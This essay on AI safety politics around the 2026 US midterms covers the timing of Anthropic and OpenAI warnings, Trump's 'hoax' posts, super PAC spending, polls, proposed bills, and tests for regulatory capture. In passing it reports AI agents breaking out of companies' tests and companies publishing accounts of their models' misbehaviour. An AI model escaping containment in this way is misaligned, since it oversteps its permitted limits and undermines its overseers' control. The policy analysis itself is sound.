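| 14 September | Trump calls fears of an AI takeover a hoax | 50 |
| 21 September | OpenAI calls for international standards | 43 |
| 26 October | Anthropic files to sell shares to the public | 8 |
| 29 October | News of a $4 million advertising campaign about AI in four House races | 5 |
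| 3 November | Midterm elections | 0 |

These warnings were mostly opinions about where AI was heading. Amodei could therefore have published his essay in any month, whereas a tester has to wait for results. That gave him more freedom to choose a politically useful day, but it also makes the choice harder to investigate, because there may not have been a finished essay to hold back. There were ordinary reasons to speak in September. Coxon's resignation had drawn attention to the subject, and AI agents had broken out of several companies' tests over the previous months.

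Trump responded on Truth Social, where he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and compared fears of an AI takeover to warnings about climate change (RTL Today, *'I am the hoax buster'*, 2026). He also said that he was a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI and that efforts to limit the technology were part of a "SICK conspiracy" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). He asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want to be regulated (Stan, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, 2026). The question implies that a company asking for rules must have a hidden reason.

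In *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Hürriyet Daily News, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said the calls for caution seemed meant to win over investors before the companies sold shares. He also thought safety would let the largest companies build a "moat" against smaller competitors. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that talk of extinction distracted from present dangers such as the military use of AI.

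Shoker's criticism is fair for military uses, which the companies' leaders had less reason to discuss. It is less fair for safety incidents, because Anthropic and OpenAI both published accounts of their own models' misbehaviour in September. Coxon's position also differed from the companies', since he had accused Anthropic of acting irresponsibly and a pause would have hurt its business. According to the Associated Press, the companies treated his post as a chance to present themselves as cautious. Companies that stand to gain from regulation can therefore benefit from a warning even when the person giving it has little to gain.

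Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that Anthropic was warning of catastrophe while planning a share sale that would speed up AI development. But *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also told investors its safety advocacy could hurt its business, by bringing investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and visa problems for staff. Lawyers encourage companies to list every risk they can think of, so the filing does not show how much the advocacy has harmed Anthropic, though Trump's public attacks on Amodei suggest that it has done some harm.

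The warnings came at a bad time for anyone hoping to get a law through Congress that autumn, because members were mostly away until after the midterms. On 16 September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of action before the midterms as essentially gone. John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, was seeking unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, for a bill requiring companies to have an AI "kill switch". He thought a broader AI bill would be impossible before the election, and probably in the weeks after it too.

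### Election money on both sides

AI money entered the campaign long before the September warnings. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), wanted light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. Its biggest donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The rival Public First network wanted stronger safeguards and had substantial backing from Anthropic. In *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Stan (2026) cites a count that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

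The largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower total for the two networks, $21.3 million. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear rejection of regulation.

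Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending up to late October went to contested general election races. Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit linked to the network, on condition that the money did not go to elections, but voters are unlikely to notice that condition. The company publishes safety findings that legislators are supposed to treat as evidence, and its chief executive was paying to elect some of those legislators. If readers react as Trump supporters did to *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden, such donations could damage the findings' credibility more than an awkward release date would.

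OpenAI's position was less clear, because its president was funding opponents of strict rules while the company called for international standards. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Did the warnings move votes?

Very few voters named AI as their main concern. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published on 30 October, compared several pre-election polls. Brent Buchanan, whose Republican polling firm Cygnal surveyed voters after the election, gave another figure at an event described in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

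| Poll | What it asked | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, national, October | Most important issue in deciding their vote | Under 0.5% |
| New York Times/Siena, battleground states, October | The same | Under 1% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Most important problem facing the country | 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1%, the lowest of the options |

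Hashim and colleagues nevertheless rejected the view that AI was irrelevant. AI ranked above crime, gun policy and racism in the battleground poll, and campaigns were paying to talk about it. The committee that runs Democratic House campaigns mentioned AI or data centres in its suggested messages for almost half of the key races. One advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction.

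Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democratic campaigns or their allies used messages about holding technology companies to account, at an estimated cost of $60 million. It argued that campaigns test their messages before spending that much, so they must have had evidence that this one worked. The argument is reasonable up to a point, but Tech Oversight campaigns for tougher rules and released the analysis days before the vote. Its count also includes advertisements about tax breaks and electricity bills, which have little to do with safety research. Curi (2026), in *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*, described the $4 million campaign late in the election as a test of whether anxiety about AI would move voters. No published result separates the campaign's effect from that of other events that week.

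Brad Carson, who leads Public First, argued that a small group of intensely motivated voters can matter even if most people rank an issue low. Suppose 1% of voters vote solely on AI and would otherwise have split evenly between two candidates. If 80% of them now choose the candidate who favours safeguards, that candidate's margin grows by 0.6 percentage points. That could decide only a very close race, and the effect would be smaller if many of these voters already preferred that candidate.

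The Democrats won by much more than that in many places. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, written the morning after the vote, Hashim (2026) expected them to hold as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats, and concluded that AI had not decided most people's votes. In South Carolina, two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Andrews's advertisements connected data centres to living costs and to loyalty to Trump, so even this result is weak evidence about voters' fear of dangerous models.

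Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost had records favouring rapid AI development. This count alone cannot show whether voters punished them for those records, because it does not compare the losers with Republicans in similar districts who had more sceptical records. If most Republicans in competitive seats favoured rapid development, most of the losers would have too in any bad year for the party.

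Local votes on data centres gave a much clearer result. The side opposing development won 40 of 41 ballot contests. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes, and thought that executives' public warnings about job losses and other risks had added to people's anxieties. That is plausible, but the ballots were about development rather than AI safety tests, residents also worried about electricity bills, water and the environment, and someone can oppose a data centre without having heard of Coxon or Amodei.

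The warnings may have added to a general unease about AI without changing many votes for Congress, as Buchanan's poll suggests. Almost nobody in the poll said that AI had driven their vote, but when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

### The bills proposed by December

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

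Democratic Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for some harm their models cause to outsiders. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

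In Kingdon's terms, the September warnings and the summer's incidents had strengthened the problem stream while the politics stream was blocked. The election changed the politics, and specialists already had proposals to offer. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act predated the vote, so the election cannot have caused all of this work. Still, the three proposals are reasonable evidence that an agenda window has opened. Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, had also said before the election that his party would call AI executives before Congress if it won the House.

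They are not yet evidence of a decision window. None of the proposals has become law, and any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January must start again. Hashim predicted that a strong law would pass in the first few months of 2027. With 56 Senate seats, Democrats would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, 11 more senators and 29 more representatives than Hashim's highest estimates for the party. Hashim suggested that Trump might sign a bill after such an election defeat, but Trump had called the main danger a hoax less than two months before the election.

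Support from several more Republicans, a scheduled committee vote or a promise from the White House would be better signs than another draft. Findings published in September and October came too late for a law before the midterms, but the delay will have given legislators in the new Congress months to check them.

### What the capture argument has to prove

The accusation against Anthropic and OpenAI combines three claims about the publisher of a warning:

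1. It gains from the rule that the warning supports.
2. It chose the release date to obtain that gain.
3. It shaped the finding to fit.

Critics often offer evidence only for the gain and treat the other two claims as obvious. Even if all three were true, they would not establish regulatory capture as Wei and colleagues define it, because that definition also requires the resulting rule to be against the public interest. A company can profit from a rule that makes everyone safer, as a seat belt maker does from a law requiring seat belts.

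| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher gains | Exemptions or thresholds that suit it; costs that fall mainly on rivals; lobbying for those clauses | Support for clauses that cost it more than its rivals; opposition to the rule |
| It chose the date for that gain | Messages linking the date to the vote; faster release of helpful findings than of unhelpful ones | A ready date just before release; a calendar fixed before the result |
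| It shaped the finding | Drafts that grew more alarming without new data; omitted results; failed attempts to repeat the work | Raw data open to outsiders; independent confirmation; prominent results that weaken the case |

To judge how much a publisher would gain from a rule, a critic has to compare its position with and without that rule. Rolfes inferred a "moat" from the companies' statements and did not identify a clause that would create one. Audits costing a fixed $10 million a year would take 10% of the revenue of a company with $100 million in revenue, but only 0.1% for one with $10 billion. A revenue threshold such as SB 53's reduces the larger company's advantage. A company may also gain from the warning itself, because customers and investors like a supplier that seems careful. That would be a reason to distrust its advertising, but it is not regulatory capture, since the company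 could benefit even if no rule passed.

The release date is usually the weakest part of the argument. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that a company times its warnings for political effect. Suppose also that a company that does this publishes within two weeks of a relevant decision 90% of the time, and a company that doesn't still publishes that close to one 30% of the time by chance. One release near a vote should then raise the legislator's estimate from 20% to 43%. But in 2025 and 2026, an AI bill, executive order or election was nearly always approaching. If a company that doesn't time its warnings would publish near one 60% of the time, the same release raises the estimate to only 27%.

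The content of a finding matters most to anyone who has to use it. If the institute in the invented case had timed its report to help the governing party, the break-in would still have worked in seven out of ten attempts. The report would be misleading if the institute had hidden 90 failed attempts, regardless of when it came out or who benefited. Legislators can therefore use a well-checked finding from a publisher with a stake in the outcome without letting that publisher write the law.

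On this test, the case against OpenAI's o1 card fails because the company opposed the bill that its finding helped. The case against Anthropic's espionage report is stronger, since Anthropic wanted more regulation than Meta or the White House did, and the report's omissions left room for exaggeration. Nobody has produced evidence that the company timed the report for the debate over state laws or altered the findings. The 2026 essays are harder to assess because they contained more forecasts and recommendations than results. Readers could reasonably discount them for self-interest, as they would any company's advice about its own regulation, and give more weight to the incident reports.

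### Opponents of regulation and governments

Firms that oppose regulation can also time and shape evidence to block rules when they would gain from doing so. When LeCun made his accusation, he worked for Meta, which published open models and had recently begun funding a political committee against state AI laws. His employer's interests do not make him wrong, and he might have held the same view in a university post. But anyone who dismisses Anthropic's report because of the company's commercial interests has to dismiss Meta's objections for the same reason.

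The backers of Leading the Future had a clear interest, since they invested in or helped run companies that new rules would restrict. Hashim and colleagues report that in the last days of the campaign, industry-backed groups argued that people did not dislike AI enough for it to change votes. These groups benefited if legislators believed this, just as safety groups benefited from the opposite claim. The timing proves little in either case, because people usually make claims about an election around the time it happens. The polls supported the industry's narrow point that few people voted mainly on AI, but the results on data centres contradicted any suggestion that the public was relaxed about the industry.

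Governments have interests too. In February 2025 Vice-President Vance suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. By May 2026 the administration was considering government review of new models before release, largely because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, describes this reversal. It also reports critics' fears that officials could use a licensing system to extract favours or to punish companies whose models gave answers they disliked. An official who warns about a model may therefore gain power over its maker, so a government's alarming findings need the same scrutiny as a company's.

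Government reassurances about AI risk need scrutiny as well. When Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax, many of his party's candidates were defending their support for data centres, so he had an electoral reason to play down the subject. His posts came two days after Amodei's essay, which suggests he was responding to it more than following a plan. In June his administration had restricted two Anthropic models on security grounds. This doesn't directly contradict his posts, since a person can worry about cyberattacks and still think a robot takeover absurd. But Trump offered no test results to support his view, and his officials had told the government's own evaluators to pause their public reports.
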